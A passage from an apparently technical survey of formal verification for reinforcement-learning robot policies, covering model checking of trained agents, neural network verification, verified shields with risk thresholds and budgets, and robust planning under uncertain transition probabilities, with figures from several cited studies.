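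The saving is smaller when obstacles move at random. On a 10 by 10 grid with two moving obstacles, the full MDP had 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The trained agent's chain still had a million states, one for each of the 100 × 100 × 100 arrangements of robot and obstacles, but only 29 million transitions, because each state had one action. Building the chain took 52 minutes. Solving it took 4 minutes and gave an average of 471 steps before a collision. The method also worked on an 11 by 11 grid but failed on a 12 by 12 one, so checking a trained policy was feasible only on slightly larger grids than planning was.

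The size of the neural network matters much less, since the tool only needs the network's output in each state. The agent also doesn't have to see the full state. In a 2026 application to bridge maintenance, *COOL-MC* defines the chain for a policy that acts on observations. The chain's states are still the true states of the environment, and in each one the tool looks up the action the agent takes for the corresponding observation. Poor sensors therefore don't make an agent without memory harder to audit, even though they can make planning undecidable.

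Like a planner's proof, the computed probability holds only for the model. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the best success probability on the standard Frozen Lake map as 0.822, slightly less than 14/17 ≈ 0.824, because the tool's model sets the chance of moving as intended to 0.33 instead of 1/3. This error is harmless, but an audit that used a badly wrong slip probability would look just as precise.

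### Most likely actions and sampled actions

Many deep RL agents output a probability for each action. An engineer can have the robot draw its action at random from these probabilities, as it usually does in training, or always take the most likely one. These are two different policies, and an audit has to check the one that will run on the robot. When the robot samples its actions, the chain's transition probabilities are averages over the actions:

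P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. Suppose an agent on the two-route grid goes north from S with probability 0.97 and east with probability 0.03. If it always takes the most likely action, it never enters a hazard. If it samples, it enters one with probability 0.03 × 0.19 = 0.0057 per trial, and over 1,000 trials the probability of at least one violation is 99.7%.

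Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared the two versions of trained agents in three simple games. They also computed the highest probability that any policy could reach:

| Game and event | Most likely action | Sampled actions | Highest for any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road safely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
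| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

The Crazy Climber agent, which climbs a wall while objects fall, never collides if it always takes its most likely action and is certain to collide if it samples its actions. The probability probably jumps from 0 to 1 because the query had no deadline. In a finite chain, if a collision remains possible from every state the agent can reach, it eventually happens with probability 1, however rarely the agent picks the wrong action. An engineer therefore can't tell from the result of 1.0 whether to expect a collision after ten steps or ten million, and would need a query with a deadline to find out.

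In Freeway, the audit also shows that a planner would do better. The agent crosses safely with probability 0.7, while some policy in the same model always crosses. During training, the agent's success rate, measured as its average reward over 100 episodes, had been 0.78. In Crazy Climber, the agent never collides if it always takes its most likely action, so a planner could only match that version. It could beat the version that samples its actions. For Avoidance, Gross and Spieker don't report the lowest possible collision probability, so it is unknown how much of the agent's 0.84 a planner could have avoided.

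Sampling also makes an audit slower because the robot reaches more states. In Avoidance, the chain grew from 625 states to 15,625, and the time to build and check it rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes.

### Good decisions in almost every state

Gross shows that checking how often an agent chooses the right action can mislead. The examples are small networks whose weights a large language model wrote directly, without RL, but the audit is the same as for a trained agent. A simulated taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met both requirements with probability 0. The remaining 1.6% is about 110 states at most, but one wrong action is enough to cause failure if the taxi always passes through the state where it occurs. In a version of the task without the fuel requirement, two networks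 chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome.

The result also depends on the property being checked. All six networks written for two jobs completed them with probability 1, but when Gross changed the task to three jobs, two of the six had a success probability of 0. The original query could not reveal this because it ended with the second job.

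### A collision rate of zero and a failed check

In an older study, an agent passed a collision test and failed a formal check, and the reason was that it never arrived. Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 6 by 6 grid while an adversary, also a Q-learner, earned a reward for colliding with it. With no defence, the agent collided in about 40% of episodes. The researchers then changed its rule for choosing actions: if the best move led into the adversary's cell, the agent took the second-best move. The measured collision rate fell to 0.00. (The standard deviation printed beside it, 0.14, is impossibly large for a rate that averages 0.00, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.)

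PRISM then computed a probability of 0 that this agent would ever reach the goal. This is consistent with the collision rate, because the agent kept dodging the adversary but never got across. The problem was also visible in the training rewards, without model checking. The agent averaged about −100 per episode, which is the score for wandering until the limit of 100 moves.

This audit was also weaker than a check of a true induced chain. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues built their chain from 100 episodes run after training, and its states record only the agent's cell. That cell alone doesn't determine the transition probabilities, because the agent's next move also depends on whether the adversary is beside it. PRISM's result is exact for the chain they built, but that chain may not match the game.

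Results for another agent suggest that it didn't. This agent received a bonus based on its distance from the goal, and PRISM calculated a 0.1 probability that it would reach the goal within 100 moves. Yet it averaged about +23 per training episode. An arrival scores at most 91 and a failure about −100, so unless the bonus inflated the average, the agent must have reached the goal in well over half of its training episodes.

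### Searching a network for an unsafe output

Many robots have no usable model of their surroundings, and their sensors return continuous values that can't be listed. Network verification can still check the policy itself. The user specifies a set of inputs and an output the policy should never produce for them, and the verifier searches for an input in that set that produces the output. It returns SAT ("satisfiable") if it finds one and UNSAT if it proves none exists.

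Suppose a tiny network scores turning at 0.4 and driving forward at

d + ReLU(2g − 1.5)

where d is the distance to the obstacle ahead, g is a number from 0 to 1 for how directly the target lies ahead, and ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot takes the action with the higher score. The rule is that it must not drive forward when d is at most 0.2. If g is at most 0.75, the ReLU term is 0, so the forward score is at most 0.2 and the robot turns. If g is larger, the forward score is d + 2g − 1.5, which comes to 0.5 at d = 0.2 and g = 0.9. The verifier therefore answers SAT and returns this input as a counterexample.

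Each ReLU unit splits the search into two cases, so a network with 32 of them has up to 4.3 billion combinations. Verifiers rule out most of these without examining them, but the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case time grows exponentially.

A faster approach computes bounds on the score over a range of inputs. For g between 0 and 0.75, the forward score must lie between 0 and 0.2, which proves in one step that the whole range is safe. For g between 0.75 and 1, the score must lie between 0 and 0.7, which is too wide to show whether the range is safe, so the program splits the range and computes bounds for each part. The aircraft study used a tool of this kind.

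### Five agents without a collision

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on Particle World, in which a robot crosses a small arena with walls and obstacles. The network's eight inputs are the distances to the nearest obstacle in four directions, the robot's position and the target's position. The five best agents succeeded in 91% to 97% of trials. None of them collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier returned SAT for all five, meaning that for each agent there was at least one input that led it to violate the safety property.

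The rule was that the robot must never move towards an obstacle by more than the distance to it. A SAT answer means that at least one combination of the eight inputs makes the agent break this rule, but not that the robot would ever receive that combination. Corsi and colleagues let each input take any value in its range and required the rule to hold for every combination of positions. A counterexample could therefore put the robot at the left wall while its left sensor reports a long clear path. Other combinations may be physically possible but occur only where the agent's policy never takes the robot.

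A researcher could show that an unsafe input matters in operation by finding a run that reaches it from a permitted starting position. An induced chain would also give the probability of reaching that input. It would help, too, to record how often the robot meets such inputs during normal runs.

Corsi and colleagues separately measured collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% for the same five agents. If the sensors were accurate, each collision involved an input on which the agent broke the rule, so there is some evidence that unsafe inputs did arise. It is unclear from the table whether the percentages refer to trials or moves. If they refer to trials, 100 trials without a collision are not surprising.

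An UNSAT answer covers only the stated rule. In a second task from the same study, a robot measures distances with seven laser beams spaced 30 degrees apart. An obstacle can sit undetected between two beams, so an agent that meets every requirement might still hit something.

### Two agents out of 780

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) applied network verification to many agents for a real robot, a Turtlebot. The robot had no map, but it was given the direction and distance of its target and had the same arrangement of seven laser beams. The researchers trained 780 agents with three algorithms and kept only those that had succeeded in at least 96% of training runs.

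Three of the six rules they checked forbid the robot from driving forward into an obstacle when it could turn away. The other three were about loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. Checking for loops involves several decisions in a row, so it normally requires a model of what the robot will see next. Amir and colleagues avoided needing one by having the robot turn exactly 30 degrees, the angle between neighbouring beams. After a right turn, six of the seven readings are the old ones shifted by one place, and only one is new. If the robot turns left and then right, it sees exactly what it saw before, and since its policy isn't random, it will repeat the two turns forever.

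| Algorithm | Agents | Could break a collision rule | Could alternate left and right forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 256 | 145 |
| PPO | 260 | 236 | 214 |

In total, 752 agents could break a collision rule, and only two, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. One of the two drove forward only if the obstacle was at least twice as far away as the other required. Collision checks usually took seconds. Checks for a full circle of 12 turns often took hours, and about 29% of them reached the 12-hour limit without an answer.

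A search that needs less computation follows the network's gradients towards unsafe outputs. It found 1,421 collision violations, while the verifier found 2,126, and it can't prove that a network has no violations. The researchers tested some of the verifier's findings on the physical robot and confirmed that the agents it had flagged were flawed. These tests show that some counterexamples can occur in reality, but not how often the robot would encounter them on its own.

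Each result applies only to the weights that were checked, so an agent that is trained further has to be checked again. Amir and colleagues saved each agent at five stages of training and found that agents sometimes obeyed a rule about full circles at one stage and broke it at a later one. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO.

The 752 failures don't show that RL itself produces unsafe agents. All 780 networks were small, with two layers of 16 units, and the results varied considerably between algorithms. A planner's policy can pick up the same defect when it is stored in a network, which is why Katz and colleagues had to check the aircraft networks too. The study also doesn't show that a planner would have done better, because it didn't include one. Without a map, there was no MDP from which to compute a policy.

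Verification can also help engineers choose among trained agents. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained agents to steer a capsule through a simulated colon, then checked 300 agents from each of two training methods against four rules. The rules forbade steering towards a brightly lit part of the image, because brightness means that the wall is close. Agents from both methods reached the end of the colon every time. None of the 300 trained with ordinary PPO passed all four checks, but three of the 300 trained with a cost limit and a Lagrange multiplier did. A pass rate of 1% is enough if the engineer needs only one agent and can easily train hundreds.

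### Current tools and their limits

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides current methods into step-wise methods, which check a single decision, and multi-step methods, which follow the robot and its environment over time. Step-wise tools are more mature. On networks trained for standard RL tasks, tools based on bounds, such as α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, scaled better than exact solvers.

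Newer tools map the whole set of unsafe inputs instead of stopping at one counterexample. For a small aircraft-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the entire set. RF-ProVe, which relies on sampling, covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. An engineer can use such a map to see how much of the input space is unsafe, but not how likely the robot is to encounter unsafe inputs, because a robot may spend most of its time in a tiny part of that space.

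Checking single decisions can also make an agent look safer than it is. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained agents with seven methods and checked them for sensor noise. For each state they evaluated, a program bounded all the actions that the network might choose if every sensor reading were off by up to a fixed amount. The safety rate is the share of states in which all of these actions keep a prescribed margin. Three of the methods compare as follows:

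| Method | Runs with a collision | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, with no safety constraint | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| RCPO, with a limit on average cost | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| VIA, He and colleagues' own method | 1.7% | 99.1% |

The TD3 agents collided in almost four times as many runs as the RCPO agents and still had the higher safety rate, because that rate counts safe states rather than safe runs. A run contains many states, and one bad decision is enough to cause a collision, so 98.4% of states can be safe while 15% of runs end in a collision. In the runs where TD3 collided, its safety rate was 85.2%. The bounds on the actions are guaranteed, but only for the states that He and colleagues evaluated, and the method doesn't follow the robot to the states that its actions lead to.

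Multi-step methods follow the robot through a run, but they need a model of the environment, and the computation required grows quickly with the length of the run. Marzari and colleagues note that there is no standard benchmark for comparing these methods, and that worst-case methods either miss rare events over long runs or greatly overstate them. The size limits for exact model checking haven't changed much. The largest model in Gross's 2026 experiments had 16,496 states, far fewer than the 1.8 million in the largest chain that the 2022 tool could solve.

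Agents with memory are even harder to verify. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, and its action depends on both those numbers and the current observation. To prove such an agent safe, a verifier has to consider every memory that a real history could produce. Marzari and colleagues explain that current tools can't identify exactly which memories those are, so the tools use a larger set and may report counterexamples that no run could reach.

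## Agents trained behind a verified shield

An audit can reveal a dangerous agent only after training, when a real robot may already have entered the hazard many times. Engineers who have a model of the parts of the environment that affect safety can use it to shield the agent during training. A model checker computes the risk of each action, the shield blocks actions that are too risky, and the RL agent learns the task with the remaining actions.

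*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposed a shield that monitors the agent's choices and corrects one only if it would break a rule written in temporal logic. The rule is absolute, for example that the robot must never enter a hazard. If the robot can slip, almost every move near a hazard carries some risk, and a shield that tolerates none may leave it with hardly any allowed moves. Later that year, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues) introduced a "δ-shield" that permits small risks. It compares each action with the safest one available, so at δ = 0.5 it allows any action at most twice as risky as the safest.

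### From a model to an action mask

Newer tools often use a fixed threshold instead of a comparison. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability that the robot ends up in a hazard if it takes this action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

Here m(s′) is the lowest probability any policy can achieve of entering a hazard from s′. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most the threshold. On the two-route grid, going north from S has a risk of 0 and going east has a risk of 0.19, so a threshold of 0.05 blocks the short route east. Even an agent that explores at random then never enters the hazard.

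A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose, then replaces the action if it is too risky. If every action in a state exceeds the risk threshold, a pre-shield allows the least risky one. This happens in cell A, for example, where the only move has a risk of 0.19.

Pranger and Könighofer's library TempestPy, which builds on Storm, produces a pre-shield in five steps:

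1. The engineer writes a PRISM model that contains only what affects safety. For a warehouse robot, this includes the positions of other vehicles but not which parcels are still on the shelves.
2. The program runs a query such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, which asks for the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state within 15 moves. It does this once, before training, and stores the risk of every action in every state.
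3. The engineer sets a threshold, such as 0.05. Changing it later doesn't require another run of the model checker.
4. During training, a function written by the engineer translates each observation into a state of the model.
5. The program looks up that state and returns an action mask, a list with "true" for each allowed action and "false" for each blocked one. At S the mask is true for north and false for east, so the agent can only go north.

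The computed risk depends on how many moves the query covers. With a limit of one move, going east from S has a risk of 0 because A isn't a hazard, so the shield would let the robot into a corridor where its only move is risky. With a limit of two moves the risk is 0.1, and with three or more it is 0.19.

Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Post-shields work with any algorithm but can bias learning, as Pranger and Könighofer warn. Suppose the agent chooses east at S, the shield sends it north, and the learning program credits the result to east. With γ = 0.99, the entry for east rises towards 0.91, the value of the long route, although going east is worth only 0.79.

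### Training beside lava

Few RL engineers know PRISM's language, so writing the model is a serious obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer therefore also built MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that generate their own PRISM models. Because the model always matches the environment, these tests are an ideal case for shielding.

In the slippery-cliff task, a robot has to reach a goal without falling into lava. On a slippery tile it slides north or south, depending on the tile's tilt, with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Pranger and Könighofer used the deep RL algorithm PPO to train agents without a shield and behind pre-shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. They averaged five runs for each setup.

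Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training. A designer who looked only at the reward could have missed these falls. The results appear as curves, without exact counts.

A stricter threshold keeps the robot further from the lava, presumably because the probability of slipping into it falls with distance. If the robot stands next to the lava on a tile that tilts towards it, its next move ends in the lava with probability 0.1, which is above both thresholds. From one cell further away, the robot would have to slip twice in a row, which has a probability of about 0.01.

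In a second task, the robot had to avoid a patrolling adversary. The shield's model let the adversary make the worst possible moves, and the threshold was 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the adversary. The unshielded agent kept earning low rewards and was still getting caught at the end of training. This shows how useful the model is, but the comparison is uneven because the unshielded agent had to get caught to learn what the shield's designers had already computed.

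Jansen and colleagues give numbers for a similar problem, the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They compared Q-learning with and without a shield over 300 training episodes:

| Maze and ghosts | Win rate, no shield | Win rate, shield | Score, no shield | Score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 ghost | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 |
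| 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 |

The shield looked only 10 steps ahead. Jansen and colleagues explain that this isn't far enough to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. The player never won in the largest maze, but the shield still raised its score considerably by helping it survive longer and collect more dots.

### Small risks add up

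These shields limit the risk of each action, not of a whole run. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current move, but the agent can take another risk on the next move, which the shield evaluates separately. If each of 100 steps carries a 1% risk, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% per step, it is 9.5%. To keep the total below 1% over 100 steps, the designer would need a threshold of about 0.01%, which might block most useful moves.

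Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold". This is true of each action, but not necessarily of the whole run. Jansen and colleagues state that a series of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. They considered a stricter version that assumes the worst later choices, but it could leave the robot with no allowed action.

A threshold of 0 is the exception. If the robot starts in a state where it can stay perfectly safe, and every allowed action keeps it in such states, no risk accumulates.

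### Why no shield can be perfect

An ideal shield would keep the probability of a violation over the whole run within a limit, whatever the agent proposed, and would never interfere with an agent whose policy already respected that limit. With a limit of 0, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield does both. For limits strictly between 0 and 1, Heck, Macák and colleagues proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that some MDPs allow no such shield.

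Their counterexample has only five states. Suppose a robot's first move makes it skid into a left room or a right room, each with probability 0.5. Each room has one safe exit and one that leads straight into a hazard. The limit is 0.5, and the agent has four simple policies:

| Policy | Exit in left room | Exit in right room | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | safe | safe | 0 |
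| Left-risky | hazard | safe | 0.5 |
| Right-risky | safe | hazard | 0.5 |
| Reckless | hazard | hazard | 1 |

Suppose the robot is in the left room and the agent proposes the hazardous exit. If the shield blocks that exit, it interferes with the left-risky policy, which respects the limit. If the shield allows that exit, it must block the hazardous exit in the right room, because otherwise it would allow the reckless policy. But then it interferes with the right-risky policy, which also respects the limit.

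The limit applies to both rooms together, but the shield checks only the room the robot is in. An audit avoids this problem because it covers the agent's whole policy. But the policy keeps changing during training, so each audit would soon be out of date.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues describe several shields that each give up part of the ideal. The optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken compared with the safest policy, weighting each risk by the probability of reaching that point. It intervenes only when the total would exceed the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. In the two-room example, the hazardous exit on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the one on the right also adds 0.5. The shield allows both, so the reckless policy ends in a hazard every time. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it doesn't guarantee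 that the agent stays within the limit.

The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent acts as dangerously as possible wherever the shield can't observe it. If the robot is in the left room, the shield treats a violation in the right room as certain. That uses up the whole limit of 0.5, so the shield blocks the hazardous exit on the left and, by the same reasoning, the one on the right. The limit holds, but neither of the moderately risky policies can use its preferred exit.

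A saturated shield also guarantees the limit, but allowing any further policy would break the guarantee. One such shield permits the hazardous exit on the left and blocks the one on the right, and another does the reverse. A third permits each exit with a probability of up to 0.5. None of these is best for every agent, so someone has to decide where the robot may take risks.

The conflict arises only if the agent can take a risk in at least two places. The two-route grid has just one, at S. For a limit of 0.05, the optimistic and pessimistic shields both let the agent go east with a probability of up to 0.26, the mixture that the Lagrange multiplier method eventually reached. With either shield, the limit holds from the first trial.

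In practice, Heck and colleagues build shields that approach a saturated one. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's past decisions, each recorded as a history and the choice the agent made after it. The program adds an entry to the allowed list only if the most dangerous policy that the enlarged list permits stays within the limit. The order of the log matters, because allowing a risky but useless choice early can leave too little of the limit for a useful one later.

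The program can also build the list while the robot operates, but it can update the list only at the end of each episode. If it updated the list during an episode, it would let a robot in the left room take the hazardous exit there and a robot in the right room take the other one. Each permission looks safe on its own, but together they allow the reckless policy.

### How much the shields allowed

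Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem. These are the results for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety on the three grids, with a limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

| Shield | Corridor, 5 × 3 | Drone, 13 × 8 | Drone, 21 × 15 |
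|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Zero-risk | 0, 2% | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| Pessimistic | 0, 2% | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| Built from a log | 0.125, 97% | 0.200, 66% | 0.200, 74% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.125, 74% | 0.240, 100% | 0.139, 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.125, 100% | 0.242, 100% | 0.586, 97% |

The zero-risk shield blocked 98% of choices in the corridor, even though the unshielded agent already met the limit. The pessimistic shield was no better on any of the three grids. The shield built from a log allowed far more choices and always stayed within the limit.

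The additive δ-shield compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio. It did best on the larger drone grid, where it allowed more choices and had fewer violations than the shield built from a log. On the smaller grid, it allowed every choice and broke the limit. The method doesn't guarantee the good result, so a designer can't rely on it. The original δ-shield behaved like the zero-risk shield, because every model had a policy with no risk, and no positive risk is within a fixed multiple of 0.

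In most cases, the share of choices a shield allowed came close to its maximum when the shield was built from about 40,000 logged steps, although the reward-seeking agent on the smaller drone grid needed more. The shields used up to about 430 MB of memory and could check at least 700 choices per second. Shields that ignored the robot's history often needed less memory, but on the larger drone grid the one for the reward-seeking agent allowed only 16% of choices.

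These experiments measured how often a shield intervened, not how well the agent did its task. An agent can still reach the goal when the shield blocks a quarter of its choices, or fail because the shield blocks a single important one. The agents' policies were also fixed before testing, so the results don't show how well an agent would learn behind such a shield.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

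In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) avoid the two-room problem by making the agent declare in advance how much risk it will allow from each possible next state. They add to each state a risk budget q, the probability of a violation still allowed from that point. When the agent chooses an action, it must also assign a new budget to every state that could come next. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, cannot exceed q, and no budget can be lower than the smallest risk achievable from the state it is assigned to.

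In the two-room example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the first move, the agent might assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which lets it use the hazardous exit on the left but not the one on the right. Another agent can do the reverse, so the shield allows both moderately risky policies but blocks the reckless one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only shields that base their decisions on what the agent has done so far. This shield also uses the agent's plan for the other room.

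Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that learns from these enlarged states stays within the limit for the whole run, during and after training. They compute the smallest achievable risks with interval iteration and use the upper bounds, because an understated risk would break the guarantee.

They tested the method with PPO on slippery grids of 9 by 9, 15 by 15 and 20 by 20 cells, with limits of 5% on the first two and 1% on the largest. The agents stayed within the limits throughout and ended with a reward at or near the maximum of 1. Learning was only slightly slower than without a shield, except on the 20 by 20 grid, where the robot had to cross a bridge or go around lava. Ordinary PPO quickly learned to head straight for the goal past the lava, while the shielded agent took much longer to find the safer route.

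Two constrained RL methods, CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, seemed to learn the limit but did not maximize the reward on any of the test problems. Neither had a model of the dangers, however, so part of the shielded agent's advantage comes from having more information.

### What shielding costs

A shield can prevent violations by preventing almost everything. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show this with two robots that share a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles, which leaves only seven free cells. The robots can see up to two cells away, can't communicate, and choose at random among the actions available to them:

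| Shield | Robots collided | Both reached their targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.273 |
| Conservative | 0 | 0.051 |
| Permissive | 0 | 0.929 |

The conservative shield often makes the robots stay where they are, so they reach their targets less often than with no shield. The permissive shield avoids this, but it needs information about what is around the robots. When the robots could see nothing, it could not provide a safe action in about a third of runs.

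The agent may also come to depend on the shield. Jansen and colleagues guarantee safety only while the shield is in use. On the two-route grid, a Q-learning agent behind a pre-shield never updates its entry for going east from S. If the entries start at 0, this does no harm, because the entry for north ends up higher. But if they start at 1 to encourage exploration, north settles at 0.91 and east stays at 1, so the agent takes the short route as soon as someone removes the shield. A neural network is harder to predict, since its value for a blocked action depends on what it learned about other actions and states.

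Shields can also affect learning. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss what a shield must do to preserve the learner's convergence guarantees. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), shields that simply reject actions offer no such guarantees in deep RL. The paper proposes a shield that instead adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions according to how safe they are.

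The most demanding requirement for a shield is usually the model. An error in it undermines the shield's guarantee just as it undermines a planner's proof. TempestPy also has to list every state of its model, which limits it to small problems. Jansen and colleagues handled much larger ones by considering each ghost separately and splitting the work into pieces of about a million states. Their largest maze still took about five and a half hours. For the Particle World agents, Corsi and colleagues reduced the computation needed to run a shield by activating it only where verification had found unsafe behaviour.

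Some recent methods don't need a complete model, but their guarantees are weaker. *ProSh* (2025) gives the agent a risk budget, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a neural network estimates the risk, and its theory covers only environments without randomness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues train a network to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of moves will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training with this method was considerably safer than training with a shield that checks single steps, and task performance was equal. Other shields, such as the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rely on transition probabilities estimated from data.

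### The planner's share of the score

The guarantee on a shielded agent's violations comes entirely from the planner, because it would hold even if the agent chose its actions at random. Learning can account only for safety beyond what the shield requires.

Credit for task success is harder to divide between the shield and learning, and the most useful baseline is a random agent behind the same shield. In Yang and Yoshida's test, the permissive shield alone raised the success rate from 0.273 to 0.929, so learning could have added at most 0.071. On the two-route grid, a random agent behind a shield with a threshold of 0.05 always reaches the goal, so learning cannot raise the success rate.

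Yang and Yoshida also trained Q-learning agents on a 3 by 3 grid. Agents that trained behind the permissive shield, and agents that trained without it and received it afterwards, reached their targets most often. Using the shield during training therefore helped mainly by preventing collisions in that period. Agents that used the conservative shield did only slightly better than random agents behind the same shield, because it left them so few useful moves.

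Jansen and colleagues don't report results for a random player behind their shield, so it is unclear how much of the rise in the Pac-Man win rate from 0.04 to 0.84 is due to learning. Pranger and Könighofer's slippery-cliff test also lacks this baseline. Its PRISM model describes the whole grid, so a planner could have computed a route to the goal directly. The test shows that PPO does better with a shield, but not that it can do anything a planner couldn't.

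The learner has a clearer role when a planner can't handle the full task but can handle the part that affects safety. In one of Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man mazes, the positions of the player and the ghosts give about 10¹² states, which their method can handle in pieces. Recording which dots are left raises the number to about 10⁵⁰. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the shield can ignore them while the agent learns to collect them.

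## Planners that must estimate their model

The main objection to verified planning, and to shields, is that the proof covers the model and not the robot. If the robot on the short route slips with probability 0.2 instead of the modelled 0.1, it succeeds with probability 0.64 instead of 0.81, and the proof cannot be used to detect the difference. The error compounds along a route. With ten risky moves instead of two, the planner would prove a success probability of 0.35, but the robot would achieve 0.11.

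### Checking whether the model still fits

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) states that verification gives confidence "only if reality matches the verified model", and proposes checking whether it does while the robot runs. The model describes motion with differential equations, and the proof covers a set of safe actions rather than a single policy. A program derives two formulas from the proof and can evaluate them at every step. The controller monitor is true for actions in the proved set, and the model monitor is true if the equations allow the last observed movement. As long as the observed movements fit the model, an RL agent may choose only proved actions. After a movement that doesn't fit, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may choose any action.

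Fulton and Platzer tested this with Q-learning on a simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, the monitored agent's policy crashed from none of 12,848 starting states, while plain Q-learning's crashed from 10,492. They then added sudden shifts in the gap between the cars on 5% of steps, a disturbance the model didn't include. The monitored policy crashed from 5 starting states and the plain one from 10,561. Neither agent drove well, though. Plain Q-learning crashed from 82% of starting states, which makes it a weak baseline, and the monitored car lost track of the car ahead from 96% of them.

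A monitor of this kind works less well for a robot that slips. If the model gives each move a slip probability of 0.1, both slips and clean moves are consistent with it, so detecting that the true probability is 0.2 requires counting slips over many moves. A program that raises an alarm at 16 or more slips in 100 moves will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time if the model is right, and will detect a true slip probability of 0.2 about 87% of the time. But on the short route, the robot will have entered the hazard about 20 times by the end of those 100 moves.

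### Intervals instead of single numbers

The alternative is to put the uncertainty into the model from the start. An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability. A robust MDP is more general and gives each action in each state a set of possible probability distributions. The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst case, as if an opponent chose the least favourable distribution after every action:

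new x(s) = max over actions a of min over P in the set for (s, a) of Σ P(s′) · old x(s′)

Suppose an engineer samples 1,000 moves beside the hazards and the robot slips on 100 of them. With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, puts the true slip probability within √(ln(2/0.05) / 2,000) ≈ 0.043 of the observed 0.1, or between about 0.057 and 0.143. The short route's success probability is then between 0.857² ≈ 0.73 and 0.943² ≈ 0.89, and a robust planner reports the lower value.

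More data narrows the interval, but slowly. If the observed rate stays at 0.1, the numbers are:

| Sampled moves | Hazard entries | Slip probability | Success on the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 to 0.236 | 0.58 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.057 to 0.143 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.086 to 0.114 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.096 to 0.104 | 0.80 to 0.82 |

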